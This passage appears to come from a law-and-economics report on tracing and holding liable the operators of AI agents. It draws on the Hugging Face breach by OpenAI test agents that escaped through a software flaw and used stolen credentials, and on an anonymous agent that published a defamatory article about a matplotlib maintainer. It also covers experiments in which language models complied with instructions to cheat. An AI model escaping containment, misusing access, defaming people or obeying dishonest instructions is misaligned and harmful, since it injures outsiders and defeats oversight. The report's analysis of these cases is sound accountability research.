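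The EU did not delay most of the Act's transparency duties, which have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. One requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If Calder were in Europe, its salesperson should therefore learn that software had sent the order, but the duty does not require anyone to name the software's principal.

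In the United States, logging duties come mainly from industry-specific rules, such as those for securities trading. Delaware's draft would require logging only from the few companies in the state's trial.

### What developers tell the public

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what companies disclose about 30 prominent general-purpose agents. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five worked through a web browser or operated a device directly, and thirteen automated tasks for businesses. The researchers searched public documents and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information on each agent, as of the end of 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections and did not test the agents.

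For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documented default practice of telling users or outsiders that they were dealing with AI. Some of these agents may still disclose it without any document saying so. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, so it may be up to Norwood, not the company that sold it the software, to tell Calder.

Websites also have trouble recognising agents. Only seven of the 30 had published stable technical details, such as internet addresses, that a website could use to check where a request came from. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

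Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents, a total of 240 entries. They found nothing public for 135 entries, or 56 percent. The share was 66 percent for business agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat assistants. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself, not only the underlying model.

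The figures on monitoring matter most for an audit. Ten agents showed a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six gave a summary of their reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only warned users who had reached a limit. For many business agents, public information did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. A company like Norwood might therefore buy an agent without knowing whether it could later find out what the agent had done.

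These figures are good evidence of what an outsider can learn before a dispute, but weaker evidence of what a court could obtain, because a company may keep thorough logs without disclosing them publicly. The survey may also have missed some practices, since the companies concerned commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The products have also had most of a year to change.

Better disclosure by each company might still leave gaps, because control of an agent is often divided. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses set up their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with them, and the customers can't inspect the OpenAI models the agents run on.

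### The Hugging Face attack: nine days to find the operator

Hugging Face had a detailed record of how AI agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, but it did not know who was behind the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The company still could not tell which model the agents ran on.

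OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents taking a cybersecurity test. The activity had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. These matches connected the two companies'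 investigations nine days after the break-in began, and OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21 July.

Both companies had good records, but neither set was enough to identify the operator. That depended on OpenAI investigating its own systems and then contacting the victim, which a criminal operator would not have done. OpenAI had also missed an earlier opportunity on 27 June, when its staff traced suspicious activity in its research network to the same cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

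Outsiders then had to wait for OpenAI to explain what had happened. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures at the end of July. OpenAI's full report followed in August. OpenAI had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and had worked with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on a separate review of the models' behaviour. Outside involvement makes this better than an unaided internal investigation, but OpenAI still controlled the underlying records.

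The agents had routed part of the attack through a test application on a cloud service. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account of this on 30 July and attributed the application to a third party, who remained unidentified.

### The matplotlib case: an operator who stayed anonymous

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him, and nobody knew who ran the agent.

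In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes using public records to investigate the agent. It worked through an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The account's history showed activity day and night for 59 hours, and the article attacking him appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, since a person would have needed sleep. The history could not show who owned the software or whether the owner had ordered the article.

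The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. In messages that Shambaugh quotes on The Shamblog, the operator calls the agent a social experiment and denies ordering the article or reading it in advance. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did.

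Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub to check this account against. He estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the article, and a 5 percent chance that a human had posed as an agent. The agent's own comments did not settle the question, because it described guidance from its operator but also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the operator later deleted the virtual machine and the server, which probably destroyed the best evidence.

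Whether the operator ordered the attack could matter a good deal in a defamation case. An operator who ordered a false article is clearly at fault, but one who left the agent unsupervised could at least argue that nobody would have expected it to attack a stranger. Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters less than many people suppose, because both possibilities are alarming.

### Ooki DAO: an organisation with nobody to accept court papers

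In 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, wanted to sue Ooki DAO but did not know how to deliver the papers. The company bZeroX had operated an unregistered trading platform on the Ethereum blockchain. In August 2021, it handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, whose members voted with digital tokens and could remain anonymous. The CFTC alleged that the founders did this to escape regulation.

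The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. A federal court in California let the CFTC deliver the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and post a notice in the DAO's online forum. The court also told the CFTC to serve the two founders, according to CoinGeek's *US court orders CFTC to serve lawsuit vs Ooki DAO founders*.

That December, Judge William Orrick rejected industry groups' objection that the DAO was a technology and could not be sued. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) sets out his reasons. The token holders controlled the keys that governed the software, so suing them as a group was not like suing the internet. The group counted as an unincorporated association, which can be a defendant without having registered. Serving the case papers through the chat box and forum was adequate because it was likely to reach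 at least some members, and the evidence showed that the DAO knew about the case.

The DAO never responded. In June 2023, about nine months after the lawsuit began, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO's website to be removed. The statute applied to any "person", which it defined to include associations. To show that an American court had power over the DAO, the CFTC relied partly on what the two founders had done in the United States. Identifiable humans therefore still mattered, even though the judgment was against the organisation.

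The Ooki case could help someone who has only an agent's email address. Calder might ask a court for permission to serve an unknown operator by replying to the agent's email, if there was evidence that a human read the replies. But California law defines an unincorporated association as a group of two or more persons, so one anonymous operator with an AI agent would not qualify, and Calder would have to sue that operator as an unnamed individual. If the agent had no operator, Calder would have no one to sue under the reasoning in the Ooki case.

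### What an identifier would have changed

An identifier would have helped most in the matplotlib case. If GitHub had required agents to carry one, linked to a verified operator, Shambaugh could have asked a court to order the release of the operator's name. An investigator could also have used the identifier to request records from each company whose models the agent had used. But the name would not have shown whether the operator ordered the article. Establishing that required the agent's instructions and messages, which the operator could delete.

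The CFTC would have gained little from an identifier, because it already knew whose platform it was. It needed a person who would accept legal papers and answer for the organisation. Company registration provides such a person. But if the CFTC was right about the founders' motives, they had abandoned an ordinary company to avoid regulation and would have been unlikely to join a voluntary register.

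An identifier would probably have failed in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach the public internet during the test, so it had no reason to give them identifiers for use there. They got out through a flaw in other software, then used other people's credentials and servers. A public directory of who operates which servers might have shortened the nine days, because Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. But it is unclear when Hugging Face found that name or whether it could have recognised it as OpenAI's.

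Norwood is more like the matplotlib operator than like a criminal, because it was careless and didn't plan to hide. An identifier on the false post would let Calder find Norwood and ask what it had told its purchasing agent and what the sub-agent had read before posting. At present, Norwood could truthfully reply that it had kept no logs. A duty to keep logs for as long as Calder can sue would fix this, but it would somewhat reduce privacy.

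## What agency theory predicts about misconduct by principals and agents

If Norwood keeps no logs and its agents carry no identifiers, Calder may never learn who was behind the false post. In that case, Norwood pays nothing for the harm and has less reason to prevent another false post. Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party acts through another, helps estimate how much weaker that incentive is. Economists developed it for human agents such as managers and salespeople, so some of its remedies do not work on software.

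### Hidden information, hidden action and agency costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages another person to perform a service and lets that person make some of the decisions. Software falls outside this definition, but most of the analysis applies to any agent whose decisions can differ from what the principal wants, including AI agents.

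A principal can lack two kinds of knowledge about an agent. Hidden information is something relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not, such as a job applicant's real abilities. Hidden action is conduct the principal cannot observe, such as how carefully an employee checks invoices. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, finds similar problems with AI agents. A company may not know in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether the assistant did it well. Norwood can see whether its valves arrived but cannot easily tell whether its agent described rival suppliers fairly.

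When the agent is software, the developer is often the better-informed party. A human applicant usually knows their own weaknesses, but Kolt notes that researchers cannot yet reliably determine what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. Norwood would learn more from the developer's test results than from asking the agent.

Jensen and Meckling divide the costs of acting through an agent into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the remaining loss from the agent's decisions that the principal would not have made. Suppose Norwood pays an employee $3,000 a year to check a sample of its agent's orders, the company that supplies the agent spends $1,000 on a guarantee against faulty orders, and the agent still wastes $5,000 on unsuitable parts. The agency costs are $9,000 a year. If checking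 every order would cost $20,000, it makes sense for Norwood to accept the waste.

That sum excludes Calder's lost customers because the remaining loss includes only harm to the principal. A company that minimises its own agency costs will therefore ignore harm to outsiders unless the law makes it pay for that harm.

### When liability makes a principal careful

Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, asks when it helps to hold the principal liable along with the agent for the agent's wrongs. If the agent can pay any judgment and contracts cost little to write, the rule makes little difference, because principal and agent can agree between themselves who will bear the loss. The rule matters much more when the agent is judgment-proof, and an AI agent is the extreme case because it owns nothing.

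If the only liable party is a judgment-proof agent, one that cannot pay damages, the agent has too little reason to take care. The business also appears to cost less than it does, so it grows too large. Making the principal liable corrects this excess growth even where nobody can make the agent more careful, because a company that had to pay for all the harm its agents caused would use them only for work that was worth the risk.

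Whether liability also produces more care depends on what the principal can observe. If an employer can easily watch a driver, it can order the driver to slow down and dismiss one who disobeys. If it cannot, it has to base rewards and penalties on whether accidents happen, and a driver with no savings has little to lose from a larger penalty. Sykes finds that a long working relationship helps, because the employer can threaten the driver's future wages. A court usually cannot threaten those wages, because bankruptcy would wipe out the driver's debt. Occasional inspections also help.

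Unlike these employers, Norwood can set its agent's software to require human approval for public posts, so it does not have to persuade the agent to ask. For precautions like this, the hidden action is mostly Norwood's own, because Calder cannot see whether Norwood has turned the approval setting on. For precautions that involve retraining the model, Norwood depends on the developer, whose work it cannot easily observe.

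Sykes also distinguishes people who chose to deal with the business from strangers. A well-informed customer will pay less to a firm that is careless or unable to pay damages, so such a firm bears the cost of its carelessness whatever the liability rule. Strangers have no price to adjust, which suggests that they will suffer more of the uncompensated harm than trading partners if AI agents remain hard to trace.

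### The probability of being traced

Sykes assumes that victims receive full compensation, which requires them to find somebody to sue. Victims of harm by AI agents may not be able to. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1,000,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. A precaution that costs $4,000 a year would halve the risk and avoid $5,000 of expected harm. Under Learned Hand's test, the principal should take the precaution because it costs less than the expected harm it avoids.

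But a principal who cares only about money will compare the $4,000 with the damages it expects to avoid. Let p be the probability that the victim traces the harm to the principal and recovers full damages. The precaution then saves the principal p × $5,000, so it pays only if

p × $5,000 > $4,000, or p > 0.8

| Probability of tracing | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving to set against the $4,000 cost |
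|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.8 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 0.25 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |

The threshold is high because the precaution is expensive for what it achieves. If it cost $500, it would be worthwhile whenever p was above 0.1. Weak tracing should therefore lead principals to drop expensive precautions first and keep inexpensive ones, such as a spending cap that takes a minute to set.

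The probability p depends on the victim both finding the principal and winning the case. If Calder has a 90 percent chance of finding Norwood and then an 85 percent chance of proving its claim, p is 76.5 percent. At that probability, Norwood would skip the precaution even though Calder would probably win.

Skipping it wastes $1,000 a year per agent, which is the harm it would prevent minus its cost. For 100,000 similar agents, the waste comes to $100 million a year.

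The reward for hiding is larger. A principal that victims can always trace would take the precaution, at an expected cost of $9,000 a year ($4,000 for the precaution and $5,000 in damages). If it could cut p to 0.3 by running the agent through an anonymous account, it would skip the precaution and expect to pay $3,000. Anonymity is worth up to $6,000 a year to the principal, while its victims, who would otherwise be fully compensated, bear an expected uncompensated loss of $7,000. Some principals should therefore be willing to pay for untraceable agents.

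### Damages multiplied by 1/p

In principle, a court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/p. If victims trace only one case in four, the court would award $4 million for $1 million of harm. The principal would then expect to pay the full $10,000 a year, and the precaution would be worthwhile again. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue that firms should face liability set by this formula for corporate wrongdoing, with p as the probability of detection.

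However, courts do not know p. They see only the cases in which a claimant found the defendant, and nobody has a reliable count of the others. If the true figure is 0.25 but the court believes it is 0.5, it will award $2 million. The precaution then saves the principal only $2,500 a year, so the principal still skips it. If the court believes the figure is 0.1, it will award $10 million, and the principal will expect to pay $25,000 a year for $10,000 of harm. The principal might then give up a useful agent.

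The right multiplier also varies by principal. A company whose agent carries an identifier linked to its legal name may have a p close to 1 and should pay little more than the actual loss, while a company that used an anonymous account should pay several times the loss. A legislature could approximate this by multiplying damages only when an agent carried no valid identifier. The size of the multiplier would still be a guess, but the rule would remove much of the financial advantage of hiding without requiring a court to estimate p in each case.

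Ordinary damages rules are another obstacle. Sykes assumes that courts cannot award more than the victim's loss. American courts sometimes award punitive damages, but usually for conduct worse than carelessness. A $4 million judgment is also of little use against a company that owns only $50,000.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

A further problem is that Norwood can affect p through its own record-keeping. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that making a company strictly liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from looking for those crimes. Looking lowers the company's expected penalties by deterring some employees, but raises them by producing evidence of the crimes that still occur. If the evidence adds more to the expected penalties than the deterrence removes, the company does better by not looking.

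Suppose Norwood could log and review its agents' actions for $1,000 a year. Its staff would catch some problems early, so the annual chance of a $1,000,000 harm would fall from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. That would avoid $2,000 of expected harm a year, twice what the logs cost. But the logs would also raise a victim's chance of a successful claim from 0.3 to 0.6. Norwood's expected damages would rise from $3,000 to $4,800 a year, and including the cost of the logs, it would be $2,800 a year worse off.

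This problem may be more serious for AI agents than for employees. An employee who hears that the company has begun checking expenses may stop cheating before anyone is caught. An AI agent may continue until somebody reads the logs and changes its instructions, so checking would still give the company incriminating evidence but would deter less misconduct.

Halving the damages for companies that keep logs would not make logs worth buying in this example. Norwood's expected damages would fall by $600, to $2,400, but the logs cost $1,000. A presumption of fault against companies without logs might work better. If it raised a victim's chance of success without logs to 0.6, Norwood would expect to pay $6,000 without logs and $4,800 with them, so the logs would be worth buying. But the presumption would help only victims who had already found Norwood. A plain legal duty to keep logs would avoid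 these calculations, provided officials enforced it.

Kolt identifies a similar danger in agency law, where a principal's liability can depend on how much control it has over the agent. If courts applied that rule unchanged to AI agents, companies could reduce their liability by supervising them less. Kolt would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

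Arlen (2012) concludes in *Corporate Criminal Liability* that deterring corporate crime generally requires penalties for both the company and the individuals who committed the crime. When an AI agent commits the wrong, there may be no guilty individual to punish, because the employee who typed the instruction may have done nothing wrong. Deterrence then depends almost entirely on the company's liability.

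### Pay, monitoring, dismissal and loyalty

Kolt considers how well each of the ways employers influence human agents would work on software. Pay would work poorly, because a bonus relies on an employee wanting money, whereas an AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions have led it to pursue. A developer could build an agent that wanted money of its own, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the same conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Many failures also come from a lack of competence. The sub-agent that got Calder's inspection result wrong would probably have made the same mistake with a bonus at stake.

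Penalties may influence an agent with a continuing budget to protect, as Arbel and colleagues argue, but they will probably not influence an agent that does a single short task.

Monitoring carries over best to AI agents. Software can record its own actions automatically, and developers can often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, although Kolt warns that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Researchers can also run experiments on AI agents that they could not run on people. Norwood could test its purchasing agent on a thousand trial orders before letting it spend any money, and learn things that a job interview would not reveal.

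Human attention limits how much of an AI agent's work people can check, and reviewers might not understand work that the agent does better than they can. Other AI agents can do some of the checking, but they may have the same weaknesses as the agents they check. Kolt adds that failures could do more damage if automated monitoring leads people to trust AI agents more.

Dismissing an AI agent can stop it from causing further harm, provided the company can operate without it and the agent does not resist being shut down. The threat of dismissal influences employees because they often earn more than they could elsewhere, but it is less useful with an AI agent, which has no wages to lose. The threat should have more effect on the developer, which loses a customer if Norwood switches to a competitor's model.

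The duty of loyalty is the hardest of these remedies to transfer. It saves the principal of a human agent from having to forbid every possible betrayal in advance. Somebody has to build that loyalty into software, and Kolt observes that this is to some extent the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The companies that build agents also have their own commercial interests. If Norwood's agent negotiated with Calder's and the same developer had built both, neither customer could easily tell whether its agent was bargaining as hard as it could.

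Even a perfectly loyal agent could harm outsiders, for example by spreading damaging claims about a supplier to get Norwood a better price. Kolt therefore argues that developers should not aim only at obedience to a single user, but leaves open whose interests an agent should serve and how to weigh them.

### Experiments on delegation

The calculations above assume that principals care only about money. Most people also dislike thinking of themselves as dishonest, which should make them behave better than the calculations suggest. Several experiments indicate that this restraint weakens when people act through somebody else.

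In experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals could get this selfish result by hiring agents who shared little, without having to ask for it.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied who gets blamed when someone delegates an unfair decision. One player could give four people five points each, or give nine points each to two of them, including that player, and one point each to the other two. The player could also delegate the choice to the other person who stood to gain. The losers could then pay to punish people. When the delegate chose the unfair split, the losers mostly punished the delegate and largely spared the player who had delegated. It is unclear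 how this would carry over to AI agents, because the delegate in the experiment had points to lose. Calder might blame Norwood more if there were no human delegate, but only if it knew Norwood was involved.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on delegation to machines. The first two main studies, with 597 and 801 participants, used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, up to 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. The methods of instructing the machine differed in how openly participants had to ask it to cheat.

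| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine an exact rule for each roll | 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to these methods, so the differences are good evidence that the method itself affected behaviour. In the second, participants chose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The methods offered different numbers of intermediate choices, which could affect how many people counted as honest, but the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead.

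The dial resembles a business telling its agent to maximise profit and not asking how. But most people instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions were less alarming. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with exact rules. The study found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

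The human and AI agents differed much more. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as human agents and paid them more for following instructions. They gave the same kind of instructions to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When told to cheat fully, Llama complied in 79 percent of cases and each of the other models in 98 percent. Many of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although this cost them money.

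A fourth study repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which was subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machine agents to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. The models complied with about 60 percent of requests to cheat fully, while human agents complied with about 25 to 40 percent across the two games.

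Refusals by human agents matter for accountability because a dishonest manager who works through employees needs their cooperation, and some of them will refuse or tell someone. Replacing the employees with AI agents removes that check unless the agents also refuse. Köbis and colleagues found that warnings usually reduced the models' compliance. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting in the particular task, and the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions. A principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add such a ban, so a developer or host would have to add it, and neither can anticipate every task.

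In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Seeing the reports helped principals choose agents that would cheat for them, whereas economists usually treat hidden information as a problem for the principal and better information as the solution. Public records of how AI agents behave could help some customers do the same, so the records would need to reach victims and regulators too.

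Delegating to machines does not always make people behave worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that it encouraged cooperation in a game where a group had to avert a shared loss. The effect probably depends on whether the task rewards cheating and whether people have to state their plan in advance.

The four models that Köbis and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about the agents that businesses use in late 2026. The results for human principals should stay relevant longer, but the stakes were tiny, and the tax game was the researchers' own variation on the earlier study, not an independent replication. Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which would raise p if someone keeps that evidence and a court can obtain it.

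These games support the prediction that people will ask for more misconduct when they can avoid spelling it out. They do not test the prediction that principals become careless when victims cannot trace them, because no participant faced a lawsuit or could pay to become harder to find. A test would need to let principals buy precautions for an agent that might harm others, and vary the chance that a victim can identify the principal. If the calculation is right, principals should stop buying the $4,000 precaution when that chance falls below 80 percent, but many would keep buying it at lower probabilities if conscience or reputation also matters.

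## What limited liability and shell companies predict about misconduct

A victim who finds the right defendant and wins in court may still collect very little. Suppose Norwood moves its purchasing agent into a subsidiary, Norwood Buying, which holds $50,000. If the agent causes $1,000,000 of harm, the victim can find the subsidiary in a company register and sue it, but Norwood normally loses only the $50,000. Norwood could do this today, because almost anyone can form a company. The same problem would arise if AI agents had their own legal entities, unless the law made those entities hold enough money or made their owners pay the rest.

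### Why the law limits owners' liability

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel set out the standard economic defence of limited liability in a 1985 article and a later book. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015), a study of American court decisions, summarises their reasons, most of which concern companies with many shareholders. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares in an airline can lose only $1,000, so the investor doesn't have to watch the managers closely or find out whether the other shareholders could pay their part of a large judgment. The shares can trade at a price that reflects the airline's business rather than its shareholders' wealth. Investors can also spread their savings over many companies.

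Hardly any of this applies to Norwood Buying, which has one owner and no traded shares. Easterbrook and Fischel recognised that many of the benefits of limited liability do not extend to a parent company and its subsidiary, as Akey and Appel (2021) note in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. Delaware's AIC would also have a single owner, so its liability shield needs another justification, such as encouraging experiments.

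In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman pointed out that company law also shields a company's assets from its owners' personal creditors. If Norwood went bankrupt, its bank could take over Norwood's shares in the subsidiary, but it could not take money from the subsidiary's account ahead of the subsidiary's own suppliers. Calder would therefore not need to investigate Norwood before deciding whether to give the subsidiary credit. Owners could hardly create this protection by contract, because they would need the consent of all their personal creditors.

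The law can provide this protection without limiting the owner's liability. Partners in an ordinary partnership are personally liable for its debts, yet the law still sets aside the partnership's assets for its own creditors. A legal entity for an AI agent could work the same way.

### Care when little money is at stake

Thompson (1991) notes in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* that limited liability does less harm to people who choose to deal with a company because, unlike strangers, they can charge more or ask for security.

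Steven Shavell analysed the effect of limited liability on strangers in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a harm that exceeds its assets.

The example from agency theory shows how large this effect can be. An agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1,000,000 of harm, and a precaution that costs $4,000 a year would halve the risk. Assume that the victim always traces the harm and wins. If A is the amount the entity has to lose, the precaution pays for the owner only if

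0.005 × min(A, $1,000,000) > $4,000, or A > $800,000

| What the entity has to lose | Owner's yearly saving in expected damages | Gain or loss after paying $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $250 | −$3,750 |
| $400,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| $800,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| $1,000,000 or more | $5,000 | +$1,000 |

Norwood Buying would still take a cheap precaution, such as a setting that halved the risk for $100 a year. Imperfect tracing raises the amount the entity must have at stake before a more expensive precaution is worth taking. If the victim had only a 90 percent chance of success, that amount would be about $889,000 for the $4,000 precaution.

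Thin capital also keeps harmful businesses going. Suppose the agent earns $3,000 a year before damages and causes $10,000 a year of expected harm. Norwood Buying expects to pay only $500 of that in damages, so it comes out $2,500 ahead each year by keeping the agent running.

A company that looks well funded may have little at stake. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), explain how debt reduces what victims can collect. Suppose Norwood Buying holds $800,000, with $750,000 of it borrowed against the company's assets. In bankruptcy the secured lender is paid before tort victims, so only $50,000 is at risk. Norwood could even be the lender and be paid first, unless a court treated the loan as capital.

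Norwood could also close the subsidiary and take the money out before anyone sued. American states commonly let claimants pursue the shareholders of a dissolved company for three to five years, up to the amount the shareholders received. That should be long enough for Calder to discover a false post, but it may be too short for a software flaw that takes years to cause damage.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to respond rationally to liability. But the rational response for a thinly funded A-corp would be to skip precautions, and a more capable agent would probably notice this sooner.

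### Small firms in hazardous industries

Companies have often kept dangerous work separate from their main assets. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put risky activities in separate subsidiaries, and that after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell planned to have independent contractors transport its crude oil.

Some industrial diseases appear decades after workers are exposed, and the damages can be enormous. A large company therefore has good reason to leave the dangerous stages of production to small firms that can close before the claims arrive. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this pattern across American industries, using a regression on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, the rate of small-firm formation rose noticeably in hazardous industries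 relative to the general trend.

Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that a very large proportion of these firms existed mainly to avoid liability, but the data do not establish this. Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the firms were subsidiaries of larger ones, and an increase in the number of firms is not enough to show why people set them up. Later economic work also showed that stricter liability can draw new firms into a hazardous industry through ordinary market forces, even if every firm can pay its debts.

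Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002) only partly supports this account. It estimated the effect of strict liability from differences in pollution laws across American states and over time. Strict liability made accidental toxic releases less frequent and less severe, which is encouraging for those who favour it for AI deployers. However, small firms, which were partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, though their number did not necessarily grow. If AI agents followed the same pattern, strict liability would make large deployers more careful, but some of the riskiest work would move to companies with little to lose.

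### Pollution after the Bestfoods ruling

Akey and Appel have better evidence, because they studied a court ruling that gave some parent companies more protection than before and left others' protection unchanged. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent company liable for a subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the ability to, while others used a narrower test. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court required all of them to use a narrow test. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, a parent is liable as an operator only if it directs work specifically related to pollution. Taking part in the subsidiary's general affairs is not enough, unless there are grounds for veil piercing.

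The study covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. Akey and Appel compared plants in the regions where the ruling had changed the law with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by about 5 to 9 percent relative to the others.

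The plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer of the changes to the production process that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Their output did not measurably increase. Akey and Appel found no similar drop in changes to operating practices, such as better record-keeping. These are presumably cheaper, so the result fits the prediction that owners give up expensive precautions first. The extra pollution was also concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries. The theory predicts this, since a parent's protection from liability matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay.

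The increase of 5 to 9 percent reflects only part of the effect of limited liability. The parents already had limited liability for most of their subsidiaries' debts, and the ruling narrowed only one exception to it.

A rule like the one in *Bestfoods* would also reward companies for supervising their AI agents less. Kolt sees the same danger in agency law.

### How often courts make owners pay

Veil piercing should make owners more careful if they expect courts to do it often. Thompson collected 1,583 reported American decisions up to 1985 and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent of them. All the successful claims involved corporate groups or companies with few shareholders. None of the nine claims against shareholders of public companies succeeded.

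The rate does not seem to have changed much since. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* combined a sample of 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014 with the results of earlier studies and found no significant downward trend.

Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil less often in tort cases than in contract cases, even though tort claims often come from strangers who never agreed to deal with a limited company. Peter Oh later separated fraud claims from the rest and found the reverse, with success rates of about 53 percent in tort and 46 percent in contract. The studies seem to differ partly because they classify fraud differently, so strangers cannot count on courts to pierce the veil more readily for them.

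Thompson warns that reported decisions may not be typical, since most disputes settle and many never reach court. But even if every victim sued and 40 percent of them reached the owner's assets, the precaution in the earlier example would still cost Norwood more than it saved. A harm of $1,000,000 would cost Norwood an average of $430,000, given a 40 percent chance of paying in full and a 60 percent chance of losing only the subsidiary's $50,000. The precaution would then save Norwood $2,150 a year, about half of what it costs. Courts would have to pierce the veil in about 79 percent of cases for the savings to cover the cost.

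In *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh describe coding 1,000 opinions by hand and then using machine-learning models to classify another 16,202. Their results suggest that thin capital and neglected formalities were important to whether courts pierced the corporate veil, contrary to an influential 2014 study.

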